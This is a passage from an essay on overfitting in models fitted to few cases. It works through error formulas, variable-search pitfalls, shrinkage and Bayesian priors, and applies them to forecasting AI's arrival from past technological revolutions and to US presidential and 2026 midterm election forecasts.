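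The out-of-sample formula assumes that the true relationship is a weighted sum, that the noise is independent from case to case and equally large everywhere, that the predictors follow a normal distribution, and that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. Ma also assumes a normally distributed outcome. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves a version without a constant and uses simulations to test it on predictors that are not normal. The theory remained very accurate when predictors were spread evenly over a limited range, as scores from 1 to 5 roughly are. When predictors sometimes took extreme values, the errors were quite a bit larger than the theory implied. Measures such as population or economic output are more like these predictors, because they differ enormously between the farming revolution and the computer age.

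For AI, the hardest assumption to defend is that it belongs to the same population as the historical cases. If AI differs in kind from steam and electricity, the analyst can't use any formula based on n and k to estimate how wrong she will be.

### When does the equation beat the plain average?

An equation can be badly overfitted and still beat the average of past outcomes. Let v be the total variance of the outcome and R the share of it that the predictors truly explain, so that s² = (1 − R)v. On a new case, the expected squared errors are

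- average: v(n + 1) ÷ n
- equation: (1 − R)v(n + 1)(n − 2) ÷ (n(n − k − 2))

The equation wins if (1 − R)(n − 2) is less than n − k − 2, which rearranges to

R > k ÷ (n − 2)

| Cases | 1 predictor | 2 predictors | 3 predictors | 5 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 67% | Never | Never |
| 8 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 17 | 7% | 13% | 20% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Before 2016, there were seventeen presidential elections with full economic data. With that many cases, two good predictors need to explain only a small share of the variance for a model to be expected to predict new cases better than the average of past cases does. With five technological revolutions, two predictors need to explain two thirds of the variance, and a model with three can't be expected to beat that average at all.

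The condition concerns the true share of variance explained, which nobody observes and which is usually lower than the share in the sample. Suppose there are eight cases and three predictors that truly explain half the variance, so that v = 2s². On the cases used to fit the equation, the expected error is 0.5s² for the equation and 1.75s² for the average, so the skill score is 0.71. On new cases both have an expected error of 2.25s², so the skill score is zero, but an analyst who saw only the first comparison would think the equation was valuable.

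When there are few cases, predictors unrelated to the outcome also appear to explain much of its variance. If the noise is normally distributed, k such predictors fitted to n cases explain k ÷ (n − 1) of the variance on average. For two predictors and five cases, that average is 50 percent, and every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The equation for the five technologies explains 95 percent of the variance, and two unrelated predictors would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

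With four cases and two predictors, the out-of-sample formula has a zero in the denominator, and the expected error is infinite. To see why, suppose an analyst draws a line through two technologies whose scores on one predictor are 3.0 and 3.1 and whose lags differ by ten years through luck alone. The slope is 100 years per point, so the forecast for a technology that scores 5 will be off by nearly two centuries. If the two scores were closer, the error would be larger. Any single equation has a finite error, but very large errors are common enough to make the average over possible samples infinite. Whole-number scores can't be arbitrarily close together, which keeps the average finite, but very large errors remain, and sometimes the data don't determine a unique equation.

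### Don't modern AI systems have more parameters than cases?

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that the expected error is infinite when the number of predictors is close to the number of cases, and that it falls again as predictors are added beyond that point. This "double descent" helps explain why neural networks can match their training data perfectly and still predict well. An analyst might hope that adding predictors would also improve a model fitted to a few historical cases.

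The second descent depends on the fitting method. When there are more predictors than cases, infinitely many sets of weights match the data exactly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest total size. One example from Belkin and colleagues has 40 cases, 100 predictors and little noise. By their formula, an equation with all 100 predictors has an expected error of about 0.67, compared with 1.04 for a forecaster who ignores them all. With five cases instead of 40, the equation's error is 0.99, hardly better than ignoring the predictors.

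Belkin and colleagues distinguish this setting, in which many weak predictors are available and nobody knows which matter, from scientific work with carefully chosen predictors. In their other example, the predictors differ in importance and the analyst knows their ranking. Using only the best 14 then reduces the error to about 0.12. Knowing which predictors matter helps far more than having all of them, but the analyst has to know this before looking at the outcomes.

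### How does a search create a false fit?

The formulas count only the predictors in the final equation. They assume the analyst chose those predictors without looking at how well they fitted, but in practice people often try several and keep the ones that fit best.

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading this can be. He generated 100 cases with 50 predictors, all of them random numbers with no connection to the outcome, fitted an equation to all 50, kept the predictors that looked most promising, and fitted a second equation to those. His computer managed ten repetitions. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, a blog post, reran the exercise 1,000 times and kept every predictor whose p-value was below 0.25. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real connection.)

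| | All 50 predictors | Only those that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of variance explained | 50% | 31% |
| Average p-value of the whole equation | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first equation's p-value of 0.50 gives no evidence that its predictors matter. The second equation looks like a strong finding with a modest number of predictors, because about a quarter of the random predictors pass the screen by luck and the test doesn't account for the ones that were screened out.

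*Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression* gives a teaching example with 48 observations, about as many as a historian might hope for. The candidate predictors are one real predictor, returns on the S&P 500 share index, and 50 columns of random numbers. A procedure that picks predictors automatically keeps 16 of the random columns, all with p-values below 0.03, and five of them look stronger than the share index.

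In Mind Matters' *Election Models*, the economist Gary Smith describes a model that matched the popular vote in all ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. Its predictors were the election-day high temperatures in nine small places, including Broken Bow, Nebraska, which he chose because he liked their names. After some of his students began inventing theories about how weather affects voting, he showed them that nine columns of random numbers worked equally well. Nine weights and a constant can match any ten outcomes, so the fit gave no information about whether temperatures predict votes. When applied to 1940, the temperature model gave Franklin Roosevelt minus 11 percent of the vote instead of the 55 percent he won.

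Smith also built a version with only five predictors, which looks more credible. Five random predictors would explain about 56 percent of the variance in ten elections. But Smith's software tried all 2,118,760 sets of five from the high and low temperatures of 25 cities. The best set's forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual votes, or about 88 percent of the variance explained, but it did terribly on the elections from 1940 to 1976.

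An analyst can find a close fit by chance after trying far fewer combinations of features in a small sample than in a large one. The five-technology equation explains 95 percent of the variation, and irrelevant features would do as well one time in twenty. If the analyst had tried ten pairs of irrelevant features, with no feature appearing in more than one pair, the chance that at least one pair did as well would be 38 percent. Those twenty features make 190 possible pairs, and trying them all would raise the chance further.

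Risk models with yes-or-no outcomes can fit chance patterns just as easily. Suppose five past transitions either did or did not lead to a major war, and a feature is as random as a coin toss. The chance that it matches all five outcomes, or is the opposite of all five, is 2/32, or one in 16. An analyst who tries 11 such features has a better than even chance of finding at least one that predicts every outcome perfectly. With 16 cases, the chance for a single feature falls to one in 32,768, so a modest number of extra cases makes a chance fit much less likely if the cases are independent.

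Coding choices also let an analyst search for a better fit, though less visibly. She has to decide whether steam power scores 3 or 4 for rebuilding, whether the clock for electricity starts with the first power station or the first factory motor, and whether two linked wars count as one. If each of the ten scores in the technology table could reasonably be a point higher or lower, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions of the table. Even an honest analyst can end up with one that makes the model look better than it is, if she rechecks only the scores of the cases that fit badly.

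According to *Bootstrap Approximation of Model Selection Probabilities for Multimodel Inference Frameworks*, researchers commonly report a selected model as if they had never considered another. The statistician Leo Breiman called this practice a "quiet scandal". For a model of past revolutions, the number of predictors and codings the modeler tried matters as much as the number in the final equation.

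### What do the remedies cost?

The simplest remedy is to use fewer predictors. Ma's comparison of larger and smaller models implies that adding a predictor to an equation with p predictors, fitted to n cases, improves predictions only if it removes more than 1 ÷ (n − p − 2) of the remaining noise variance. For a third predictor, that threshold is about 2 percent with 50 cases and a quarter with eight. With five cases, even a second predictor has to remove more than half. Breiman and Spector (1992) similarly found that the best equation has fewer predictors when new cases have their own predictor values rather than repeating those in the original data.

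Using fewer predictors means leaving out some real causes. Even if price affects how fast a technology spreads, an analyst with five cases may forecast better by ignoring it. She also has to choose which predictors to drop without looking at the outcomes, or she is again searching for whatever fits them best. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compared methods using data on 128 cancer patients, only 25 of whom had the event to be predicted. Starting with nine predictors and letting the data eliminate the weak ones led to about as much overfitting as keeping all nine.

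Another remedy is shrinkage, which keeps the predictors but pulls their weights toward zero. *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) explains it as accepting some bias in return for less variance. Suppose the true weight is 5 and the estimate has a standard error of 10. Using the estimate unchanged gives an expected squared error of 100, and ignoring the predictor gives 25. Multiplying the estimate by 0.2 gives 20, the lowest error any multiplier can achieve. But if the true weight is 20, multiplying by 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 260, much worse than the 100 from leaving the estimate alone.

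The analyst therefore has to estimate how much to shrink the weights, normally from the same few cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, conclude that shrinkage helps on average but is least reliable when an analyst needs it most. They measured the uncertainty in the multiplier applied to the weights of a model that predicts blood pressure from seven predictors. With 262 patients, the estimated multiplier was 0.94, with a 95 percent interval of 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, it was 0.78, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.21. The estimate from 50 patients called for more shrinkage, but its interval was too wide to show whether the weights should be cut by more than half or increased.

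The equation fitted to five technologies forecasts 5 years for AI, and shrinking its weights pulls that forecast toward the average of 40. Multiplying the weights by 0.43 gives 25 years, while multiplying them by 1.21 gives minus 2. The right multiplier would be even more uncertain with five technologies than with fifty patients.

An analyst can also average many models instead of choosing one. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated Freedman's exercise with 40 cases and 20 random predictors. They fitted all 1,048,576 possible equations and averaged the results, counting an equation more if it fit better and less if it used more parameters. A predictor's weight counted as zero in every equation that left it out. The 95 percent intervals from this average contained the true weight of zero about 96 percent of the time. When a standard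 procedure selected one best equation, the intervals for the predictors it kept contained zero only 42 percent of the time.

Lukacs and colleagues also tried a predictor with a real but weak effect of 0.05. The selection procedure kept it mainly when chance had exaggerated its effect, so the estimate averaged 0.168 when it was kept, more than three times too high. Model averaging gave 0.031, which is much closer but more than a third too low.

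With five cases, the penalty that Lukacs and colleagues use is infinite for an equation with two predictors and a constant, so the equation for the five technologies gets no weight. An equation with one predictor would have to explain more than 98 percent of the variance to get more weight than the plain average. Price fall alone explains 90 percent, so it gets a weight of about 1 percent. Because the method avoids overfitting by giving the predictors almost no weight, its averaged forecast for AI is 39.5 years, close to the naive baseline of 40 and far from the original equation's 5.

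(Giving every predictor the same weight is another remedy, with a long record of its own.)

### How much does the prior decide?

Bayesian methods handle small samples by adding information from outside them. Before seeing the cases, the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown quantity. These probabilities are called a prior, and she then updates them using the cases. Shrinking weights toward zero is equivalent to using a prior centred on zero. She could also centre it on another value, such as an estimate from economic theory.

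For a simple risk model, a prior can work like the imaginary trials in Laplace's rule. If it is worth a events in m imaginary cases, then

estimated risk = (a + observed events) ÷ (m + observed cases)

Suppose one of five past transitions led to a catastrophe. The table shows what three analysts would conclude from that record, and what they would conclude if there had been 100 catastrophes in 500 transitions.

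| Prior | Risk before any data | After 1 in 5 | After 100 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (1 event in 100 imaginary cases) | 1% | 1.9% | 16.8% |
| Laplace's rule (1 in 2) | 50% | 28.6% | 20.1% |
| Worried (10 in 20) | 50% | 44% | 21.2% |

The three estimates range from 2 to 44 percent with five cases, but are within five points of one another with 500. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* describes the usual Bayesian estimate as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. The five real cases get 5 percent of the weight in the sceptic's estimate and 20 percent in the worried analyst's.

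A very vague prior doesn't reduce overfitting, because it has almost no effect on the least-squares weights. *Dangers of the Defaults* warns about the preset priors in statistical software. One widely used program starts with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000 for each weight. In an equation for productivity lags, that would make a change of 100,000 years per point unremarkable. A prior strong enough to prevent overfitting in five cases will also heavily influence the answer. In the simulations in *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, narrow priors pulled the estimates strongly toward themselves when data were sparse and lost their influence as the sample grew.

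A Bayesian can reply that five cases contain little information, so conclusions should depend mostly on what else we know. The other methods also rely on outside assumptions, though less openly. Leaving a predictor out of an equation amounts to being certain that its weight is zero, and using least squares amounts to assuming, before looking at the data, that absurdly large weights are as plausible as small ones. A stated prior at least gives critics a number to dispute. The simulation study on informative priors endorses them for small samples if researchers choose them transparently, and the oncology guidelines note that Bayesian inference, unlike many standard methods, doesn't rely on approximations that need a large sample.

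This reply is right that the method is legitimate, but the forecast can still be inaccurate. Bayes' rule ensures that the analyst combines the prior and the data consistently, but a bad prior will still give a bad answer. Medical researchers can often base a prior on earlier trials of similar drugs. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, which studied trials that recruited too few children, suggests consulting experts and earlier research, and strongly recommends repeating the analysis with other priors. A forecaster of transformative AI has no earlier trials to consult, so her prior has to come from theory or from judgments about AI itself, and those are usually what her critics dispute.

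She can at least publish the forecast her prior gives with no historical cases next to the forecast that includes them. In the table, the sceptic moves from 1 to 1.9 percent and the worried analyst from 50 to 44 percent. These numbers show readers that the two analysts disagree because of what they believed before they looked at the five transitions, and that arguing about the history would do little to settle their disagreement.

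## How well have models fitted to past elections predicted the next one?

Election forecasts can show how much overfitting harms models that careful people build for real use, while random numbers can show only that overfitting happens. Political scientists have published forecasts before US presidential elections since the 1980s, mostly using two or three predictors and data from 10 to 20 past elections.

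### One equation, term by term

Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, introduced one of the best-known fundamentals models, "Time for Change", in 1988. It has three predictors, which Abramowitz, in *Will Time for Change Mean Time for Trump?*, lists as the president's approval rating at midyear, economic growth in the second quarter of the election year, and whether the president's party has held the White House for one term or longer. The outcome is that party's share of the votes cast for the two main parties. A version fitted to the 16 elections from 1948 to 2008 is

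vote share = 47.3 + 0.107 × net approval + 0.541 × growth + 4.4 × first term

Net approval is the percentage of people who approve of the president minus the percentage who disapprove. Growth is an annual rate, and "first term" is 1 if the party has held the White House for only one term and 0 otherwise. In the model, ten points of net approval add about one point to the party's vote, and a party seeking a third term in a row starts 4.4 points lower than one seeking a second.

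Rasmussen Reports' *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election with Slight Edge* lists the 2024 inputs as a net approval of −18 for President Biden, growth of 2.8 percent and a single Democratic term. With those inputs, the equation predicts 47.3 − 1.9 + 1.5 + 4.4 = 51.3 percent for Kamala Harris. She won 49.2 percent. Abramowitz's own forecast that year, which used updated weights, also predicted that she would narrowly win both the popular vote and the Electoral College, but she lost both.

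The 2020 election shows how a fitted model can fail when an input falls outside the range of past cases. During the pandemic, US output fell at an annual rate of about 33 percent in the second quarter, nearly four times as fast as in any earlier election year since 1948. With that figure and President Trump's net approval of about −19, the equation gives him 32 percent of the vote, but he won 47.7 percent. Abramowitz saw the problem in advance and sensibly used approval alone that year, but he had to decide on grounds outside the model that its estimate of growth's effect no longer applied. An analyst who gives AI a higher score than any past technology has to make the same kind of decision with less evidence.

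The Yale economist Ray Fair uses no approval ratings or polls. In *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share*, Fair (2026) describes the theory behind an equation he first estimated in 1978. In his theory, voters judge parties by past economic performance, and enough of them will switch parties for the economy to affect the result. His tests on elections since 1916 suggested that voters consider only the party in power and ignore how the economy did when the other party last governed. His economic measures are inflation and growth in output per person. According to PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, he also assumes that incumbents have an advantage, voters favour change after two terms, and there is a slight bias towards Republicans.

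James Campbell's "trial-heat" model combines the economy with polls that ask people which candidate they prefer. Early polls are poor forecasts by themselves. Campbell (1996), in *Polls and Votes*, found that June polls had a median error of 7.3 points in the 12 elections from 1948 to 1992, while always predicting an even split would have given a median error of 4.4. Because leads usually shrink before election day, Campbell's equation takes only a little over half of the president's party's poll share in early September, then adds about twice the second-quarter growth rate (not annualised) and a constant of almost 23 points. A candidate with 60 percent in the polls and average growth gets a forecast of around 56 percent.

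### The record from 1992 to 2016

The table shows forecasts of the vote share for the president's party, with the size of each miss in brackets. The last two columns show the misses of two naive baselines. One always predicts 50 percent, and the other predicts that the party will repeat its share from four years earlier.

| Election | Actual share | Abramowitz | Campbell | Even split missed by | Previous result missed by |
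|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 46.6 | 46.3 (0.3) | 47.1 (0.5) | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 1996 | 54.7 | 56.8 (2.1) | 58.1 (3.4) | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 50.3 | 53.2 (2.9) | 52.8 (2.5) | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 2004 | 51.2 | 53.7 (2.5) | 53.8 (2.6) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2008 | 46.3 | 45.7 (0.6) | 52.7 (6.4) | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 52.0 | 50.6 (1.4) | 52.0 (0.0) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | 51.1 | 48.6 (2.5) | 50.7 (0.4) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
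| Average miss | | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Both models beat a forecast that simply repeats the previous election's result. Compared with always predicting an even split, which takes no knowledge of the economy or the polls, Abramowitz's model has a skill score of 0.25 and Campbell's has a score of about 0.04, which is no real improvement. If we square the misses to give large ones more weight, Abramowitz's score rises to 0.49 and Campbell's falls to −0.22, almost entirely because of its miss in 2008.

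Abramowitz's forecasts were closer than the even split in four of the seven elections and further away in three. Seven elections are too few to be confident even about his advantage.

Most readers want an election forecast to predict the winner, which a forecast of an even split can't do. Each model correctly predicted the popular-vote winner in six of the seven elections. Always picking the president's party would have been right in five. Before the 2016 election, Abramowitz's model had picked the popular-vote winner every time since 1988. It then predicted that Trump would win the popular vote, but he lost it by two points while winning the presidency.

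Fair's record is more erratic. In 1992 he forecast 55.7 percent for President George H. W. Bush, a miss of 9.1 points. In 2000 he missed by half a point, closer than either Abramowitz or Campbell. In 2016 he gave Hillary Clinton about 44 percent, about seven points too low. Fair says he has not changed the equation since the 1992 election, except to re-estimate the weights after each vote. That makes his later misses more informative than those of a model whose author keeps changing its predictors.

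Fair also forecasts the vote for the House of Representatives. His *2024 Post-Election Reflection Series* reports that he first predicted 46.7 percent for the Democrats and finally 47.4 percent, and it calls these predictions accurate. The Democrats actually got 48.7 percent. The final prediction's miss of 1.3 points is small, but a prediction of an even split would have missed by the same amount.

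Forecasters who use similar inputs can reach different answers. In late August 2024, *The political economy model presidential forecast for 2024*, which relies on presidential popularity and economic growth, predicted a nearly even race. The same model had correctly predicted a Biden victory in 2020, even though one might have expected the pandemic to make it fail.

### Claimed accuracy and later misses

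Campbell and Kenneth Wink reported in 1990 that the trial-heat model had an average out-of-sample error of 1.1 points. In 1996, after adding the 1992 election and making two small technical changes, Campbell reported an average error of less than 1.33 points and no error above 3 points. He predicted each of the 12 elections using weights estimated from the other 11.

Over the next six elections, from 1996 to 2016, his forecasts missed by 2.6 points on average, about twice as much. If the true average were 1.33 points and the errors followed a normal distribution, misses this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Excluding 2008 raises that probability to about one in nine.

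Campbell was unlucky in 2008. He made his forecast in early September, and a week later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and set off a financial panic. But a forecaster has to allow for such shocks, and 12 elections are too few to estimate how often they happen. A model fitted to a few calm cases will look more accurate than it is, even if its weights are exactly right for calm years.

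Another likely reason for the gap is how Campbell chose which polls to use. He compared polls from seven points in the campaign, from mid-June to early November, using the same elections. He chose early September because those polls fitted well and still gave an early forecast. When he then left out an election to test the weights, that election had already influenced his choice of poll. His test was stricter than measuring the fit to old elections, but easier than predicting an election that hadn't happened.

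Other forecasters claimed more on weaker evidence. Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice said their model had "predicted" 10 of the last 11 elections, but they had fitted it to those elections after the results were known, as a political scientist noted in The American Prospect after the 1992 election. They had also proposed three different models in three elections. In 1992 they forecast that Bush would win 57.5 percent of the electoral votes, and he won 31 percent. Fair had also revised his equation after the 1976 election, changing whether Gerald Ford counted as an incumbent, which improved the fit.

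The American Prospect also pointed out that forecasters didn't report margins of error. The writer calculated that Abramowitz's 1992 forecast should have carried a margin of 5 points either side and Fair's a margin of 8. For the models that forecast electoral votes, the margins were 18 percentage points for Campbell's state-by-state model and 29 for Lewis-Beck and Rice's. Fair missed by 9.1 points, so the result fell outside even the 8-point margin, although the writer concluded that such a margin meant nobody could call the forecast wrong.

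### How wide should the range be?

Lauderdale and Linzer found that, besides uncertainty about the weights and the choice of predictors, forecasters usually neglect the uncertainty in converting the popular vote into electoral votes. Two candidates can split the national vote almost evenly and finish far apart in the Electoral College, depending on which states each carries.

Lauderdale and Linzer built a Bayesian model that forecasts each state separately and allows for all three sources of error. Its 95 percent intervals extend about 10 points either side of the forecast for single states and about 7 for the national vote. If the errors are roughly normal, a forecast that the president's party will get 52 percent of the national vote implies only about a 71 percent chance that it will win more votes than its rival. For a state forecast of 52 percent, the chance is about 65 percent.

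The later record fits the national interval fairly well. All 14 forecasts by Abramowitz and Campbell in the table fall within 7 points of the result, though Campbell's 2008 forecast missed by nearly that much. An interval this wide implies an average miss of about 2.8 points, somewhat more than either model's actual average. Lauderdale and Linzer may therefore have been slightly too cautious about these two models, but not about Fair's, which missed by more than 7 points in 1992 and by about 7 in 2016.

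In every US presidential election since 1992, the president's party has won between 46 and 55 percent of the two-party vote, so a 14-point range around any plausible forecast covers nearly every result that anyone expected. An interval that wide is well calibrated, but a reader could learn almost as much from a list of past results.

### Campbell's defence

The models drew their harshest criticism after the 2000 election, when George W. Bush became president although the leading models had favoured Al Gore. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the episode a "fiasco". Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, replied that this criticism was misplaced because the major models predicted the popular vote, which Gore won, and had never forecast the Electoral College.

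Campbell also objected to judging all the forecasts together. They ranged from 50.8 to 60.3 percent for Gore, who won 50.3 percent, so the best missed by half a point and the worst by ten. By Campbell's standards, five were very inaccurate, but three, including Fair's and his own, were reasonably good or better. He argued that since the forecasts were percentages, we should judge them by how far off they were rather than as right or wrong.

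This is a good argument, and it also applies to praise. A model that predicts 60 percent of the vote for Gore deserves no credit for picking the popular-vote winner if the result is nearly a tie.

Campbell proposed three benchmarks for judging the size of a forecast's error, based on the elections from 1948 to 2004. Predicting an even split, or the past average for the president's party, missed by 4.5 points on average. Polls taken around Labor Day, in early September, missed by 4.0, and polls taken just before the election missed by 2.3. He would call a forecast "quite accurate" if it missed by less than 2.3 points and "quite inaccurate" if it missed by more than 4.5.

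But presidential elections have become much closer, which makes the old benchmark too lenient. The years after 1948 included landslides, such as those of 1964 and 1972, in which a forecast of an even split was far off. From 1992 to 2024, that forecast missed by an average of only 2.2 points, so someone who made it in all nine elections would count as quite accurate on Campbell's scale. A model that missed by 3 points each time would count as reasonably accurate, even though it did worse than predicting an even split.

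Campbell anticipated part of this problem. He noted that naive guesses do well in close elections, and recommended comparing models with the average benchmark over many elections because no single year gives a fair comparison. Nobody in 1992 could have known that the next nine elections would all be fairly close. But a benchmark from one period can't show whether a model has been useful in another, so the comparison has to use the same elections for both.

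Campbell was also suspicious of ranking the models by overall quality. Lewis-Beck had proposed an index that combined accuracy, simplicity, reproducibility and how early the forecast came, and it placed Abramowitz's model first and Campbell's sixth of seven. When Campbell recombined the same scores with more emphasis on accuracy, his own model came first and Abramowitz's third. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. His model's move from sixth to first supports his argument that both formulas are arbitrary.

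Critics had also accused forecasters of data mining, which means trying predictors until something fits. Campbell answered that the models rest on a theory of how voters judge the party in power, and that forecasters should revise them as they learn. He suggested that an election without the sitting president on the ballot is only partly a verdict on that president. Theory does limit which predictors forecasters try, but a lucky revision can improve the fit to old elections as much as a useful one. Campbell made his suggestion before the 2008 election, in which the president wasn't running, and his model then had its worst miss.

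### The November 2026 midterms

US midterm elections decide the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but not the presidency. The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a special issue on forecasting the midterms of 3 November 2026. The editors' introduction, *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue at PS* (Kenny and Leiter, 2026), describes 17 articles and two unusual difficulties, extreme partisan polarization and the mid-decade redrawing of many House districts. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026), an announcement from mid-October, reports that all 12 House forecasts favoured the Democrats. The Senate forecasts were split, but most predicted that the Republicans would keep a narrow majority.

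The Democrats won both chambers easily. By 22 November, they had won at least 258 House seats, with four races undecided, including two heading for a December runoff in Louisiana (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). That left the Republicans with between 173 and 177 seats, down from the 220 they won in 2024. In the Senate, the Democrats won a 56-seat majority. The previous balance was 53 Republicans to 47 Democrats (Stanton, *Who will win the midterms?*, 2026).

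The 12 House forecasts picked the right party, but they count as far fewer than 12 independent successes because the forecasters predicted the same election, often from the same approval ratings and economic figures.

Their forecasts of the number of seats differed much more. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, started with a model based on presidential approval, income growth and when the election fell in the president's time in office, then adjusted it for local conditions, candidate quality and time in office. Their versions forecast Republican losses of 17 to 33 House seats and six or seven Senate seats.

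A closely related model did much better. Quinn, Brush and Smith (2026), in *Updating the Fundamentals*, revived the political economy model of Lewis-Beck and Rice, whose presidential forecast had failed in 1992. The polling firm Gallup had ended its 88-year series of presidential approval ratings in 2025, so they replaced that input with one based on averages of other polls. They forecast Republican losses of about 42 House seats and 9 Senate seats, and the Senate figure was exactly right. The political scientist Seth Masket used a simple model to forecast a loss of 46 House seats.

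Whiteley (2026), in *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data*, tried to get around the shortage of cases by using all of the roughly eighty congressional elections since the end of the Civil War. He split the data to look for changes in how people voted over time. His model predicted 237 House seats and 47 Senate seats for the Democrats. The House prediction was at least 21 seats too low, and the Senate prediction was 9 too low.

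*The Transmission Problem* (Carson and Whitford, 2026) presents evidence that voters' behavior has changed, which makes older elections less useful for forecasting. Between 1976 and 2024, House races became much more closely tied to national politics. The weight on a district's presidential vote nearly tripled, while campaign spending and the quality of challengers came to matter far less. Carson and Whitford's model, which lets the weights change over time, predicted elections outside its sample better than a model with fixed weights. It then forecast 205 Republican seats, with an 80 percent interval of 185 to 224. Republicans won at least eight fewer seats than the bottom of that range, even though Carson and Whitford had argued that forecasters should widen their intervals.

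Algara, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting a Democratic Resurgence?*, tested their model more thoroughly, with 34 rolling-origin forecasts for each chamber, each using only information from before the election it predicted. They forecast 196 Republican House seats, with a 95 percent interval of 160 to 221, and 51 Republican Senate seats, with an interval of 42 to 61. Both central estimates were far from the results, but both intervals contained them. The researchers also said that other versions of their Senate model forecast a Democratic majority.

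Professional analysts weren't reliably better than the equations. Two weeks before the midterms, the Cook Political Report expected the Democrats to gain 10 to 20 House seats (News From The States, *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track*, 2026). Polls also pointed to a Democratic wave, but they understated its size, according to Rothschild's *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026).

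### What would the simplest rule have predicted?

The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms since 1946, according to The Rational Moderate's *Six Things People Believe About the Midterms, Checked Against the Data* (2026). From that record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 19/22, or 86 percent, that the president's party will lose seats in the next midterm. The Republican majority is so thin that almost any loss would give Democrats control of the House.

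Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, offers a narrower reference class. Under Republican presidents since 1954, the Democrats had won the House in every midterm except 2002, when the Republicans probably benefited from public support after the September 11 attacks. That is nine out of ten, and Laplace's rule gives 83 percent. (In many of those years the Democrats held the House whoever was president, so this class probably flatters the rule.)

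Some of the models were no more confident than this. Carson and Whitford gave the Democrats an 80 percent chance of winning the House. In *Demslide or republican resilience?*, Quinlan and Lewis Beck (2026) used long-term patterns in party performance to give them a 78 percent chance, and expected them to fall short of a landslide. These two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.048 for this one event, against 0.019 for the rule based on 18 out of 20. In *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections*, Enns, Farah and colleagues (2026) gave the Democrats a 90 percent chance, for a score of 0.01.

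A simple rule can also forecast seats. From 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost an average of about 26 House seats in midterms. Subtracting 26 from the Republicans' 220 gives 194. The table compares this forecast with the others, assuming that the Republicans end up with 175, the middle of the possible range.

| Forecast | Republican House seats | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 220 | 45 |
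| Cook Political Report | 200 to 210 | 25 to 35 |
| Carson and Whitford | 205 | 30 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 187 to 203 | 12 to 28 |
| Whiteley | 198 | 23 |
| Algara and colleagues | 196 | 21 |
| Average midterm loss | 194 | 19 |
| Quinn and colleagues | 178 | 3 |
| Masket | 174 | 1 |

The average loss was a more accurate forecast than those from Carson and Whitford, Whiteley, Algara and colleagues, and the Cook Political Report, and more accurate than most of the range Tien and Lewis-Beck gave. Only the forecasts from Quinn and colleagues and from Masket were clearly more accurate.

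The average also gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty. Past midterm results for the president's party vary from a loss of 63 seats to a gain of 8. If we treat the 20 results as draws from one normal distribution, the 80 percent prediction interval for 2026 is about 165 to 224 Republican seats. Carson and Whitford used extra information to narrow this to 185 to 224, but the result fell between 165 and 185.

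A forecaster using only the same rule would have called the Senate a toss-up, because the president's party has lost an average of between three and four Senate seats in midterms and the Democrats needed to gain four. Taken together, the special issue's forecasts also pointed to roughly a toss-up.

Enns and colleagues report that their model, tested on information from at least 100 days before each election, has picked the right winner in 96 percent of House districts since 1996. But most districts are safe for one party, so a forecaster could also be right in most of them by assuming that each will vote as it did last time. Even in the 2026 landslide, a net change of about 44 seats leaves close to 90 percent unchanged if few districts switched the other way. The model is therefore useful mainly for predicting the remaining districts. Enns and colleagues also examined the races that experts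 considered toss-ups and found that chance couldn't explain the model's success there, which is better evidence for the model than the 96 percent.

### The danger of crowning the closest model

With a dozen forecasts, at least one will often be close by luck, so a close forecast doesn't show that Quinn and colleagues or Masket have found the right model. If 12 people each drew a number at random from a normal distribution with the average and spread of past midterm losses, there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one came within three seats of a loss of 45. The case for Quinn and colleagues' model is stronger because they also got the Senate right, although a party that loses badly in one chamber usually does in the other.

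It is even unclear which forecast was most accurate, because the size of the Republicans' losses depends on the starting count. Measured from the 220 seats they won in 2024, they lost between 43 and 47, a range that includes Masket's forecast of 46 but not Quinn and colleagues' 42. Stanton counts 218 Republicans just before the vote, because some seats had changed hands or fallen vacant. Measured from 218, they lost between 41 and 45, which includes 42 but not 46.

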